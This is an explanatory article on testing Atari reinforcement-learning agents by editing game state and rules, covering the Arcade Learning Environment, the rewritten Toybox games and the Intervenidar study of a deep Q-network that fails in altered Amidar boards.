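# Testing Atari agents by altering the game: Toybox and other rewritten Atari games

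## What the Atari emulator does not let researchers test

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Since about 2012, researchers in the field have used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977, as one of their standard tests. A program plays a game for millions of frames, and the researchers report its score. A high score shows that the program plays the unaltered game well, but not what it has learned. Several research groups have therefore written open-source versions of Atari games in which they can move an enemy, delete a brick or change the angle of a ball, and then observe how a trained program copes. They wrote new versions because the software that runs the original games lets researchers adjust very little.

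### Three games

In Breakout the player slides a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks at the top. Each brick the ball hits disappears and scores points, and the player has five lives, according to the *Breakout* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the Atari research software. A player who opens a narrow channel through the wall can send the ball up behind it, where it bounces off the ceiling and quickly destroys many bricks. The game has two identical walls worth 432 points each, so a perfect game scores 864, according to *TOYBOX* (Foley, Tosch and colleagues, 2018), a paper on a set of rewritten Atari games.

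Amidar is a maze game like Pac-Man. The player walks along the lines of a grid and scores the first time they cross each line segment. Five enemies patrol the same lines, and touching one is fatal, though the player can jump to get past.

In Space Invaders, the player moves a cannon left and right along the bottom of the screen and shoots at rows of aliens above. The aliens move sideways, step down towards the ground and drop bombs. Three shields above the cannon give some cover until fire wears them away. The player loses by running out of lives or letting the aliens land.

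### How an agent learns from the screen

An agent is a program that picks an action at each step of a game, using what it has learned from reward. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on the input it receives. In the Atari experiments, the policy is a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that are adjusted during training. The reward is normally the change in the game's score from one step to the next.

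Many agents also compute value estimates. The value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes *a* and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less:

q(s, a) = expected value of R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁, R₂ and so on are the rewards at the following steps, and γ, the discount factor, is usually a little below 1. A tester can compare such an estimate with the reward the agent goes on to collect. If the agent predicted many points but collected few, it overestimated its position.

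Three training methods recur in the experiments. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2013), from DeepMind, introduced the deep Q-network, or DQN. A DQN estimates the value of every available action and usually picks the one with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the best estimate for the next screen. Advantage actor-critic, or A2C, learns a policy and a value estimate together from many copies of the game running at once, and makes an action more likely when it turns out better than the estimate. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, also adjusts the policy directly but limits how far each update can change it.

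Mnih and colleagues gave their network no information about the particular game and no access to the emulator's internal variables. It received only the last four pictures, each reduced to 84 by 84 grey pixels and stacked together. A single frame of Breakout shows the ball's position but not its direction, and four frames in a row show both. Agents built this way usually repeat each chosen action for four frames, so at 60 frames a second they make about fifteen decisions a second.

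They also clipped the reward during training, counting every gain in score as +1 and every loss as −1. Atari games score on very different scales, and clipping let them use the same training settings for all seven games they tried. However, the clipped reward does not distinguish large gains from small ones. In Breakout, the points for a brick depend on its colour, but a clipped agent earns the same reward for every brick, so its training never rewarded it for preferring the more valuable ones.

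### The emulator

An emulator is a program that imitates the hardware of an old machine so that the original software runs on it unchanged. The Arcade Learning Environment, or ALE, wraps an Atari 2600 emulator called Stella in a layer that turns each game into a reinforcement learning problem. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) describes how the agent sends one of 18 joystick actions, and ALE returns the new screen, reads the score and checks whether the game has ended. Part of the attraction was that commercial programmers had made the games for human players, so no researcher could have designed them to suit a favoured method.

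Besides the screen, ALE offers one view of what is happening inside a game, the console's working memory, which holds only 128 bytes (*Learning to Play*, 2026). Those bytes contain nearly everything about the state of play. In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) observe that the memory and the joystick inputs together are enough to work out the emulator's next state. But the bytes are not labeled, so nothing in the memory shows which one holds the ball's horizontal position and which holds the number of lives left.

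Bellemare and colleagues trained some agents on the raw memory and others on features of the screen. To their surprise, the memory agents did no better overall, even though the memory held the game's actual state. The screen shows objects laid out in space, and that structure is apparently hard to extract from the bits in memory.

ALE does let a researcher vary a few things. It can save and restore the complete state of the emulator, so a researcher can try several continuations from one moment of play. Later versions also give access to the game variants that the original programmers built into the cartridges. The Farama Foundation's *Environments* page lists twelve modes and two difficulty levels for Breakout, sixteen modes and two difficulty levels for Space Invaders, and one mode with two difficulty levels for Amidar. A researcher can choose among these variants but cannot use them to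 remove one enemy from the standard game.

### Same game, same start

Most Atari results come from agents playing the same game they trained on. Bellemare and colleagues proposed separating training from testing, but only for the learning method. They tuned its settings on five games and reported results on fifty others. On each of those fifty, a new agent trained for 5,000 episodes (an episode is one play of the game) and was then scored on 500 more episodes of the same game. This split guards against a learning method that suits only the five tuning games, but not against an agent that suits only one version of one game.

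Foley and colleagues concede that fitting an agent closely to its training game is reasonable if the agent will only ever play that game. But a score in that game cannot support researchers' claims that the agent has grasped a strategy or can generalise.

The problem was worse in the original ALE, which was fully deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same actions always produced the same result. Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018) point out in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that if an agent always picks its highest-valued action, it will play 100 identical games, so its average score over them gives no more information than the score from one game.

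A program can score well on a deterministic game without perceiving the screen at all. Machado and colleagues showed this with the Brute, which ignores the screen, searches for a sequence of actions that has scored well before, and repeats it. After 50 million frames it averaged 1,432 points in Space Invaders, against 673 for DQN, and 6,909 in Asterix, against 3,501. It did badly in the other three games tested, scoring about 1 in Freeway, where DQN scored 32.

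### Moving an agent off its usual path

Researchers responded with several ways of disturbing the game. The most common is the idle start. Before the agent takes over, the tester sends a random number of do-nothing moves, typically between 0 and 30, so moving objects have shifted a little when play begins. After that the game is as deterministic as before. *First return, then explore* (2020), a paper on agents for hard Atari games, notes that idle starts still permit strategies timed to the exact frame, which no human could repeat reliably.

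Idle starts have no effect in some games. Breakout stays frozen until the player presses the fire button, so thirty idle moves leave it unchanged. Nagarajan and colleagues instead generated 1,000 random sequences of 55 to 95 moves, ranked the final positions by a trained DQN's value estimates, and drew 100 starts from the top 250. They ranked the positions because random play often left the agent in a hopeless one, but they acknowledge that the ranking favours positions in which a DQN may do well.

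A second practice starts the agent from positions reached in human play. *Massively Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) introduced this practice along with Gorila, a version of DQN spread over many machines. For each of 49 games, the researchers sampled 100 moments from a professional player's games, handed control to the agent at each one, and counted only the points the agent then added. On a scale where random play is 0 and the professional is 100, ordinary DQN scored about 70 in Asterix and 67 in Wizard of Wor from idle starts. From human starts, it scored below random play in both, and in four other games.

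That is good evidence that DQN's skill was narrower than its usual scores suggested, but it is hard to tell what made the agent play worse. A moment from the middle of a professional's game differs from the agent's own games in the positions of the player and the enemies, the objects already collected, the lives remaining, and perhaps the speed of play. The test changes all of these at once, and any of them could have been the cause. Machado and colleagues add a smaller complaint, that scores are hard to compare because an agent that takes over late in a game of Pong cannot reach the full 21 points however well it plays.

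Their own remedy, sticky actions, affects the whole episode. At every frame there is a 25 per cent chance that the emulator ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. That is the highest rate at which human play-testers noticed no lag in the controls, according to the Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications*, and ALE now applies it by default. Under sticky actions the Brute's score fell from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders and from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix. The scores of DQN, trained and scored under the same conditions, changed much less, from 673 to 687 and from 3,501 to 3,123.

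Sticky actions show that DQN was not repeating a fixed list of moves, but they do not show what the agent responds to instead. It might follow the ball, or it might react to some pattern of bricks that happens to correlate with the ball's position in ordinary play. Delaying a quarter of its actions would not show which it was doing.

All of these practices act on the game through the joystick, so they can only produce situations that some sequence of moves would reach, and they change other parts of the game along the way. Suppose a tester makes fifty random moves in Amidar before handing over to the agent. The player is now somewhere new, the enemies have moved along their tracks, some segments count as crossed, and the score has gone up. If the agent then runs into an enemy, the tester can't tell which of these changes caused the failure. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring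 and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as confounding, the statistical term for when two possible causes vary together and the data cannot separate them.

### Changing one thing

Researchers can solve this problem with a controlled experiment. They make an intervention, which is a deliberate change to the game's state or rules with everything else held fixed. The game's state is the set of variables inside the game, such as positions, bricks and score, not the pixels drawn from them.

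Take a trained agent in the middle of a game of Breakout. The researcher pauses the game, removes one brick from the upper left corner, and lets play resume. The ball has the same position and speed, the paddle is in the same place, and the score and lives are unchanged. The researcher also runs the agent from the same moment with the brick left in, which is the unaltered condition. If the agent plays differently in the two runs, the brick is the reason. (Where the agent or the game involves chance, one pair of runs will not do, and the researcher has to compare averages over many.)

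Removing the brick from the game is different from removing it only from the picture. If a researcher painted over the brick in the image that the agent receives, the input would look much the same, but the ball would still bounce off the invisible brick and the score would still rise. That would test how the network handles a misleading image. Witty and colleagues use this distinction to separate their work from adversarial attacks, in which a researcher alters an input image to make a network fail. An agent cannot be expected to play well on an arbitrary scatter of pixels, but a change to the game's state produces an accurate picture of a position that a competent player should be able to handle.

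Changes to the rules need more care than changes to the state. If the enemies in Amidar move differently, the best way to play may change, so a drop in score doesn't mean quite the same thing as it does after a change to the state. Witty and colleagues treat rule changes separately, as a question of whether an agent can transfer what it learned to a new task.

These tests are possible in ALE, but a researcher would have to find where the 128 bytes of memory store the ball's position and the state of the bricks, then repeat the search for each new game. Foley and colleagues judged that their own tests of Breakout would have taken "significant time invested into reverse-engineering RAM locations". A second paper titled *TOYBOX* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) lists claims that had gone unchecked for lack of a better tool, including the popular claim that Breakout agents learn to dig tunnels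 through the wall. Largely the same group wrote both papers, and they decided that rewriting the games would be easier.

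## How Toybox rewrote Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders

John Foley, Emma Tosch, Kaleigh Clary and David Jensen, of Smith College and the University of Massachusetts Amherst, called their rewritten games Toybox. They wrote the games in Rust, a language suited to fast code, and added a layer in Python, which most machine learning researchers work in. They presented Toybox at a 2018 workshop with tests of Breakout only. In the longer 2019 paper, Tosch and colleagues added tests of Amidar and Space Invaders. They chose these three games because each is a different type (a paddle game, a maze and a shooter) and because most readers would probably know them.

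Other researchers had built adjustable games for studying agents, but these were new games or simplified versions of old ones. Foley and colleagues preferred to copy commercial games, which no researcher had designed to suit an experiment. Copying also lets researchers repeat ALE results in Toybox, to the extent that the copy resembles the original.

Tosch and colleagues defend Atari games against critics who considered them too simple to test agents because their programs are so short. They argue that a few lines of rules can generate an enormous number of positions, and that researchers still don't understand how agents play even Breakout, which many regarded as solved.

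### Four requirements

Tosch and colleagues set four requirements for a game whose main user is a learning algorithm and not a person.

1. Toybox had to draw its screens on the computer's main processor alone. Modern games usually draw on the graphics processor, but a neural network in training needs that chip for itself. The group therefore wrote a small graphics library of their own.
2. It had to run at least as fast as the emulator, because an agent trains on millions of frames.
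3. Researchers had to be able to change a game by editing data. Rust is a compiled language, so anyone who changes the code must translate the whole program for the machine again before running it. A researcher who wants to delete a brick in Breakout or redraw the maze in Amidar should not need to do that, or to know any Rust.
4. Toybox had to work through OpenAI Gym as a direct substitute for ALE.

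Gym is a Python library that gives every game the same few commands. The *reset* command starts a game, and *step* takes the agent's action and returns the next screen, the reward and whether the game has ended. Training programs use only these commands, so a researcher can switch from ALE's Breakout to Toybox's by loading a different game. Foley and colleagues add that the researcher must process the screens in the same way for both.

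### How fast it runs

Tosch and colleagues timed both systems on a MacBook Air, averaging 30 trials of 10,000 steps. They measured each game once by calling it directly from Python and once through Gym. The figures are in thousands of frames per second.

| Game | ALE, direct | Toybox, direct | ALE, through Gym | Toybox, through Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 52 | 230 | 3.4 | 7.2 |
| Amidar | 61 | 250 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
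| Space Invaders | 55 | 120 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

Toybox runs Breakout more than four times as fast as ALE when called directly, but only about twice as fast through Gym, and in Space Invaders the advantage shrinks to a third. Toybox is faster still when it draws its screens in grey, but the comparison excludes this.

Gym slowed both ALE and Toybox by roughly 95 per cent. Tosch and colleagues don't explain why, but the time per frame makes the cause fairly clear. A frame of Breakout takes ALE about 19 microseconds and Toybox about 4. Through Gym, the same frame takes 294 microseconds with ALE and 139 with Toybox. Nearly all of that time goes on work around the game, such as running Python code and copying pictures in memory. Each step involves moving a colour screen of 160 by 210 pixels, which is about 100,000 bytes. ALE's maintainers met the same problem years later, when they built a faster way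 to run many games at once. According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes* (2026), memory transfer was the largest bottleneck there, and they cut the copies per screen from three to one.

Most of Toybox's speed advantage through Gym must come from a lighter layer around the game rather than the faster game itself. If Gym had added the same delay to both systems, Toybox would have reached only about 3,600 frames a second in Breakout, against ALE's 3,400, but it reached 7,200. At these speeds, fifty million frames of Breakout take about four hours in ALE and just under two in Toybox, before counting the time the network spends learning.

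### Config and State

Every Toybox game keeps its data in a Config record, which holds what a researcher would normally set once at the start of an episode, and a State record, which holds what may change from one frame to the next.

Some values belong in both the Config and the State. Toybox's *Developing New Games*, a guide for programmers adding a game, explains that the Config also stores the starting values of things that change during play, because the program needs them to restart the game. The State then keeps their current values. In Amidar, for instance, the Config lists the enemies with their starting places, and the State tracks where each one is now. A researcher therefore edits the Config to change how the next game will begin, and edits the State to change the game in progress.

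Toybox can export either record as JSON, a plain-text format of named values that nearly every programming language can read. This met the group's third requirement because the researcher changes only the text that the program reads, and the compiled program stays the same.

A researcher can edit only the values that the programmer put into these records, which limits the "total control over environment dynamics" that Tosch and colleagues describe. The guide recommends moving fixed numbers from the code into the Config but doesn't require it. To change a number left in the code, a researcher has to edit the Rust program and recompile it.

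### Replacing Amidar's enemies

A researcher can pause a Toybox game at any frame, export its data, edit it, write it back and resume play. Pausing takes no special effort because the game advances only when a program requests the next frame.

Tosch and colleagues print the code for one such experiment, which replaces Amidar's enemies with ones that chase the player.

1. It asks Toybox for the current Config and receives it as JSON, which Python turns into an ordinary set of named lists and values.
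2. It replaces the list of enemies with an empty list. At this point the edited game has no enemies at all.
3. It adds five new entries to the list. Each has the type "EnemyTargetPlayer", a starting position, a starting direction (right) and a field for whether the enemy has seen the player, which begins empty. An enemy of this type wanders at random until the player comes into its line of sight, and then heads for the player.
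4. It writes the edited Config back to Toybox.
5. It resets the game through Gym, and the trained agent plays until it dies or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The script logs every step and runs 30 trials.

The agent's code, the maze and the number of enemies all stay the same. The agent is not told that the enemies now follow a different rule.

Because this script edits the Config, each test begins with a new game. Removing a single brick halfway through a game of Breakout would require editing the State instead. The group wrote each of its 2019 experiments in fewer than 200 lines of Python, not counting the code that loads the trained agents.

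### What a researcher can set

In Breakout, a researcher can choose which bricks are present and the ball's starting angle. Tosch and colleagues also suggest varying the ball's speed and acceleration, how it bounces off the paddle, and the background image.

In Amidar, a researcher can redraw the grid and choose how many enemies there are, where they start and how they move. Enemies can follow a fixed list of positions, sweep diagonally up and down the board, turn at random at each junction, or chase the player. The group also tested agents without the jump that normally lets the player escape.

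In Toybox's Space Invaders, the adjustable parts include the arrangement of the aliens and the three shields. The game also has both random and targeted enemy behaviour.

A researcher can read all of this as well as change it. In the Space Invaders experiment, the group used a simple query to record the cannon's horizontal position throughout play. With only ALE's screens, they would have had to write a program to find the cannon in each picture. A researcher can also save an altered game as a file and send it to another laboratory to run the same test.

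### Acceptance tests

In software engineering, an acceptance test checks whether a finished program does what its users need before they agree to use it. Foley and colleagues proposed testing trained agents the same way, since they are also software that people might want to rely on. The tester states a requirement in ordinary terms, for example that the agent can return the ball whatever its starting angle. The tester then builds game states that require that ability, defines success and failure in advance, and sets a time limit. An agent that passes is fit for use, at least in that respect.

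Machine learning researchers usually test a program by training it on part of their data and measuring its average accuracy on the rest. An acceptance test instead checks whether one trained agent has one particular ability. Much of its appeal is that an agent with a high average score can still fail it. A tester can find out that an agent can't do something before the situation comes up in play.

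The idea rests on a claim by Foley and colleagues that an agent which has learned a concept should perform about equally well in similar states. This is reasonable, but the tester has to decide which states are similar and what to require of the agent. A person may think that a ball arriving from the left and one arriving from the right pose the same problem, while an agent may have met one far more often than the other in training. An agent could also fail a requirement that sounds reasonable and still win most games. Foley and colleagues claim only that Toybox makes it possible to state and check such requirements, not that their own requirements capture what it means to have learned Breakout.

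Tosch and colleagues point out that if one agent copes with a ball angle it never saw in training, then its training method can produce an agent with that ability. To find out how often the method will do so, a researcher has to train many agents from different random seeds and test them all.

### Monitoring and families of games

The group proposed two further uses for Toybox but tried neither in these papers. The first is to read the game's variables during training to check how much time an agent spends in an undesirable state, so that a researcher could stop or restart the training early. Training can take a long time, and an agent sometimes settles early into a poor habit that it never leaves. Researchers usually guard against this by training many copies from different random seeds and hoping that some do better, which takes a lot of computation. Tosch and colleagues suggest that the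 same monitoring could also detect an agent that is losing skills it had already learned.

The other is to generate families of games. A researcher could define many versions of Breakout whose balls move at slightly different speeds, train an agent on some versions and test it on the rest. Atari research has mostly lacked this separation between training and testing games. The researcher could also order the versions from easy to hard, either to train an agent in stages or to find where a trained agent starts to fail. Varied games can also help explain an agent's behaviour. An agent that avoids Amidar's enemies may be watching them or may have memorised their usual paths. Its ordinary play would look the same either way, so the researcher would have to change how the enemies move to find out which.

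### What ALE allows now

Tosch and colleagues wrote in 2019 that none of their four experiments was possible in ALE, because each one has to resume play from a state the researcher has modified. At the time, ALE could save and resume a game, as the *Arcade Learning Environment Technical Manual* (Machado, Hausknecht and Bellemare, 2018) describes, but it had no command for changing the saved game. Their claim was a fair description of what ALE offered its users, though a little strong, because ALE could also convert a saved state into raw data and back, and a programmer could perhaps have edited that data.

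In September 2021, according to the Farama Foundation, version 0.7.0 of ALE added a setRAM command, which writes a new value into the console's memory. The same version made copying the random number generator with a saved state optional. If two runs in a controlled comparison start from the same saved moment with the same random numbers, sticky actions occur at the same frames in both, so a lucky or unlucky delay is less likely to explain a difference between them.

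A researcher can therefore now remove a brick from a saved game of the original Breakout and compare the agent's play with and without it. The difficulty that Foley and colleagues described in 2018 remains, because the memory still has no labels. In the browser version of ALE, for example, the command for editing memory takes only a byte's number and its new value, according to the Farama Foundation's *WebAssembly (WASM) Support* page. OCAtari's *Alter RAM while playing* describes a script that helps with the search. The user pauses an Atari game, enters a memory position and a new value, and checks whether an object has changed colour or moved. The user has to repeat this trial and error for every game. An edited byte might also contradict another byte about the same object.

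The 2019 claim still holds for some experiments more than others. The tests that removed bricks or shields look feasible in the original games today, because bricks and shields change during play and the game must store them in memory. The test of launch angles would only partly work. The group started the ball at 72 angles, five degrees apart, but the original Breakout uses a limited set of angles, as Foley and colleagues note.

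The Amidar experiment remains much harder in ALE because the rule for how the enemies move is part of the cartridge's program, which setRAM does not change. A researcher could impose a different rule by writing new enemy positions at every frame. Writing a position only once would probably achieve nothing. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching the game that the enemies follow a stored list of positions, so a moved enemy would jump back to its usual path.

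### The state of the code

Toybox is no longer in active development, while ALE is still being developed and released its latest version in August 2026. The Toybox Python repository last changed in April 2022, and it had 35 open issues when an index of open-source projects last checked it in August 2025.

Toybox is harder to run today because its developers designed it as a direct substitute for ALE. They built its Python layer on top of the Atari class inside Gym, according to the Toybox README. ALE's maintainers moved that class in September 2022 and warned that this would break some existing code. In May 2024 they replaced Gym, which was no longer maintained, with its successor, Gymnasium. Toybox's developers have confirmed that their code works with Python 3.6 and 3.7, but the current version of ALE requires Python 3.10 or later, according to the package page for *ale-py* (Bellemare,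 Naddaf and colleagues, 2026). Researchers repeating the original experiments will therefore probably need either to use old versions of Python and Gym or to rewrite Toybox's Python layer.

The games do not depend on Gym. The developers moved the Rust code to its own repository, and the Toybox package built from it contains the three Atari games, a configurable grid world and the code that connects them to Python. Someone could write a new Gymnasium layer around this package without changing the games.

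The first public release of Toybox contained only Breakout, and the developers said they would publish the other games and the testing code once a journal or conference had accepted their work. A separate repository, which they describe as frozen, now contains sample tests and code for training agents. Their paper on the acceptance testing framework remains unpublished, but they offer a draft to anyone who emails them.

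## Amidar: starting a trained agent in states it could never have reached

Emma Tosch and David Jensen, two of Toybox's developers, also worked with Sam Witty, Akanksha Atrey, Jun Ki Lee and Michael Littman on Intervenidar, a separate rewritten game that copies only Amidar. Witty and colleagues used it to test a deep Q-network that plays Amidar well, and found that it mostly could not cope with small changes to the board. In their paper's opening example, they filled in one line segment of the maze before play began and changed nothing else. The trained agent then collected roughly a tenth of its usual reward.

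The player has to fill all 88 segments of the maze to finish the level. Filling one in advance puts the agent slightly closer to the end and takes away only the points for that segment, so nearly all of the lost reward must come from how the agent played.

The group presented the work at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and released the full paper in December 2018. In November 2021 Witty and colleagues published a journal version in *Applied AI Letters*, adding Kaleigh Clary, another Toybox developer, as an author. Its abstract repeats the 2018 conclusions and adds that the analysis concentrates on deep Q-networks. The percentages and charts discussed below come from the 2018 version.

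By default, Intervenidar's five enemies follow a table of positions over time that copies their movement in the original game. A researcher can instead give them a rule that depends on the track around them, such as walking round the perimeter. The researcher can also add segments to the maze, mark any segment as filled, and place the player and enemies anywhere without editing the program's code.

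### On-policy, off-policy and unreachable states

Witty and colleagues sort a game's possible states by whether and how an agent could reach them. On-policy states are those the agent reaches by following its own policy from the normal start. Off-policy states are those it could reach from there only by playing differently. Unreachable states are valid positions that no play from the normal start would reach. A maze with one filled segment and the player still at the starting point is unreachable, because a player can fill a segment only by walking along it.

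A small grid illustrates the division. The player must move right at every step and can choose only whether to go up or down as well. It can never reach the upper left corner from its fixed starting square, but it could reach the goal if it started in that corner.

"Valid" means that the game's own rules determine what happens next, so a scatter of random pixels does not count.

The Amidar agent has very few on-policy states. The game is deterministic, so the agent always repeats the same playthrough and reaches only the positions in it. Its usual score measures how well it repeats that playthrough.

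Witty and colleagues match each group of states with an ability, which they call repetition, interpolation or extrapolation. The last two names come from prediction problems, where interpolating means predicting between known data points and extrapolating means predicting beyond them.

- Repetition: for every on-policy state s, |v̂(s) − v_π(s)| < δ and v\*(s) − v_π(s) < β.
- Interpolation: for every off-policy state s and every action a, |q̂(s, a) − q_π(s, a)| < δ and q\*(s, a) − q_π(s, a) < β.
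- Extrapolation: for every unreachable state s and every action a, the same two conditions as for interpolation.

Here v_π(s) is the expected discounted reward when the agent follows its policy π from state s, v̂(s) is the agent's estimate of that reward, and v\*(s) is the most that any policy could expect. The q versions are the same quantities when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. The thresholds δ and β are small. In each definition, the condition with δ requires the agent to estimate its future reward accurately, and the condition with β requires it to play nearly as well as possible. Interpolation and extrapolation cover every action, so the agent must also be able to recover from a move it would not have chosen.

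A tester can try only some of the states, so no experiment could show that an agent meets these demanding standards, though one clear failure is enough to show that it doesn't. Witty and colleagues never fix values for δ and β, so the definitions are mostly useful for choosing which states to test and what to measure there.

### Total accumulated reward and value estimate error

The experiments use one measure for each condition. Total accumulated reward, or TAR, is the reward the agent collects from a state onwards, without discounting:

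TAR(s) = expected value of R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + …

Value estimate error, or VEE, is the agent's estimate minus the discounted reward it goes on to get:

VEE(s) = v̂(s) − v_π(s)

A positive error means that the agent expected too much.

TAR alone can mislead because some states offer more reward than others. In a hopeless position, even the best agent scores nothing. If an agent predicts no reward there, its VEE is correctly zero. TAR works better for comparing two agents in the same state, since the best possible reward is the same for both. Nobody knows the best possible reward in most Amidar states, so Witty and colleagues also trained a separate agent on each altered setup to find out how much reward it allows.

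### Producing the test states

The baseline agent was a DQN with three refinements that were standard by 2018. It estimated the value of the situation separately from the advantage of each action, corrected for overestimated values during training, and replayed its most instructive experiences more often. Like other Atari agents, it saw four grey frames at a time and learned from clipped rewards. Its training reward levelled off after about 50 million actions.

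Witty and colleagues produced off-policy states in three ways, none of which requires a rewritten game. In each, either another player or the agent itself played for 100 to 900 steps, in increments of 100, before the test began.

- For human starts, four people played 30 games each. The group picked 75 games that lasted more than 1,000 steps and took nine positions from each. Every such game continued for at least another hundred steps after the last position taken, so none of the positions was already lost.
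- For agent swaps, the tested agent took over in the middle of another trained agent's game. The group used five agents with different training or network sizes as sources, and never tested an agent on its own states.
- For random actions, the agent played normally and then made 10 or 20 random moves before resuming its own policy. These moves could leave the player right beside an enemy.

Creating the unreachable states did require Intervenidar. The group made five kinds of change, all before play began. The last column of the table gives the reward of an agent trained on the altered setup, as a percentage of the baseline agent's reward in the unaltered game.

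| Change | Detail | Agent trained on this setup |
|---|---|---|
| Segment added | one new vertical segment in a random place | 94 |
| Enemy shifted | one random enemy moved 1 to 20 steps along its path | 74 |
| Enemies removed | one to four random enemies | 14 |
| Segments filled | one to four random segments, none adjacent | 77 |
| Random player start | any free tile not right next to an enemy | 90 |

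### The agent that stood still

Witty and colleagues report most of their results in charts, with few exact figures, but the pattern is clear. The baseline agent did worst when the player started in a random place or when some segments were already filled. In these games it mostly stood still, and it often died without crossing a single segment. Episodes that started in unreachable states were shorter than those that started in off-policy states, and the gap between expected and actual reward was larger.

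The agent overestimated its prospects in every off-policy and unreachable condition. In the unaltered game, its errors were small, and its estimates were too high about as often as too low. The training method's correction against overestimation evidently did not carry over to unfamiliar states, perhaps because training can correct an estimate only when the agent acts and sees the result.

Across the experiments, value estimate error was high where reward was low. Witty and colleagues take this as a sign that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge a state's value. That may be true, but the pattern is partly a result of how the two measures are defined. VEE is an estimate minus the reward the agent collects, and TAR is that same reward, apart from discounting. If reward falls and the estimate stays the same, the error rises by the same amount.

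The charts strengthen the effect because they show VEE divided by TAR. Suppose two agents, A and B, collect the same rewards but make different estimates. The numbers are invented and ignore discounting.

| Start | Reward of each | A's estimate | A's error | A's error ÷ reward | B's estimate | B's error | B's error ÷ reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 11 | 1 | 0.1 |
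| Small change | 5 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Large change | 1 | 10 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Agent A's estimate is 10 in every state, so it contains no information about the state. Its error still rises perfectly in step with its falling reward. Agent B's estimate stays close to the reward it will actually get and is always off by 1, so its error is unrelated to its reward. Dividing the error by the reward, however, makes B look ten times worse after the large change than in the unaltered game.

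The link between error and reward therefore adds little to the finding that reward fell. The direction of the error is more informative, because an agent on an unfamiliar board could have underestimated its reward instead of overestimating it. A chart of the raw estimates against the reward collected would show how far the estimates dropped, if at all.

### What 14 per cent means

The agents trained on altered setups provide a comparison for the baseline agent. If an agent of the same kind can learn to earn 90 per cent of the normal reward from random starting places, then those places are not inherently bad, and the baseline agent that stood still there was playing badly. The same reasoning applies to the added segment, where an agent trained on that setup earned 94 per cent.

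But the agent trained with enemies removed earned only 14 per cent of the baseline reward, and the change to the game can't explain so low a score. The enemies follow a fixed table, so they don't respond to the player or to one another. An agent could repeat the baseline agent's moves from the unaltered game, and with fewer enemies on the board it would survive at least as long and fill at least the same segments. (Amidar does give a bonus for catching enemies at certain moments, but Witty and colleagues consider such extra features unimportant to their results.) The best possible reward with enemies removed is therefore at least about equal to the baseline's.

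So the 14 per cent shows that something went wrong in training. The varying number of enemies probably doesn't explain it, because the agent trained on random player starts also faced a varied setup and reached 90 per cent. The training run may have been unlucky, and Witty and colleagues report no runs from other random seeds that would rule this out.

A yardstick agent's score is only a lower bound on what a state allows, because a low score may just mean that the agent failed to learn to play well there. The 77 per cent for filled segments is probably low for this reason, since filling four of the 88 segments removes less than 5 per cent of them. In the enemy-removal test, the yardstick would make almost any agent look good. An agent that kept a third of its normal reward would score twice as much as the yardstick agent and still play far below what the position allows. The baseline agent's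 own score in the unaltered game is a better yardstick for that test.

A tester can check more directly that good play is possible from off-policy states. Lan, Zhang and Hsieh (2023), in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?*, ran a form of agent swap on simulated robots that have to walk without falling. They took states from the middle of one agent's best runs and handed control to another agent. The original agent had finished a high-scoring run from each state, so good play from there was possible. As a further check, they measured how often the original agents failed from those states.

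With a humanoid robot, agents trained with PPO failed from 3.9 per cent of the states they had reached themselves but from 81.6 per cent of the states other PPO agents had reached. With a four-legged robot called Ant, the figures were 1.0 and 3.5 per cent, and Lan and colleagues attribute these low rates to four legs making it easier not to fall. Failing from other agents' states is therefore common but not inevitable, and it depends on how easy it is to fail at the task.

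They also examined agents trained with another method, soft actor-critic. On the humanoid, these agents' value estimates averaged about 590 in their own states. In states they took over from other agents of the same kind, the average was 305 if they then kept walking and 103 if they then fell. The estimates thus gave some warning of failure. This is consistent with the overestimation in Amidar, because an estimate can drop a long way and still be too high.

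### Why one filled segment might matter

Witty and colleagues recorded the activity of the network's last layer, the numbers from which it computes its value estimates, and measured how far each test state lay from the training states in this layer. The agent played worse in states that lay further away, and the states with filled segments or a random player start were the furthest. The researchers conclude that the agent did not "recognize" these states. A network could also fail by responding to a new state as if it were a familiar one and making moves that no longer fit, but that seems less likely here.

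This may also explain why the agent stood still. If the last layer's activity is unlike anything in training, training has not corrected the values the network computes from it. The network might by chance give the highest value to staying put or walking into a dead end. The picture then hardly changes, so the agent is likely to keep making the same choice until an enemy arrives.

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) describes a mechanism, called policy confounding, that may explain why a single filled segment can affect the network so strongly. As an agent settles on one way of playing, it sees only the situations that result from it. Things that are unrelated in the game as a whole can then always occur together in the agent's experience, and the agent can learn to rely on the wrong one.

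Their main example is a maze with a green goal and a purple goal. At the start the agent sees a green or purple signal, and it is rewarded for reaching the goal of that colour and penalised for reaching the other. The agent can remember the signal, but after some training it always takes the upper route after one colour and the lower route after the other. It can then choose the goal from its position alone. Suau and colleagues trained agents with PPO in this maze and then added a patch of ice that made them slip from one route to the other. The agents could no longer choose the right goal, although in the original maze they could have walked to every place they slipped to. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a follow-up paper, lists the robot relay results among the evidence for the same effect.

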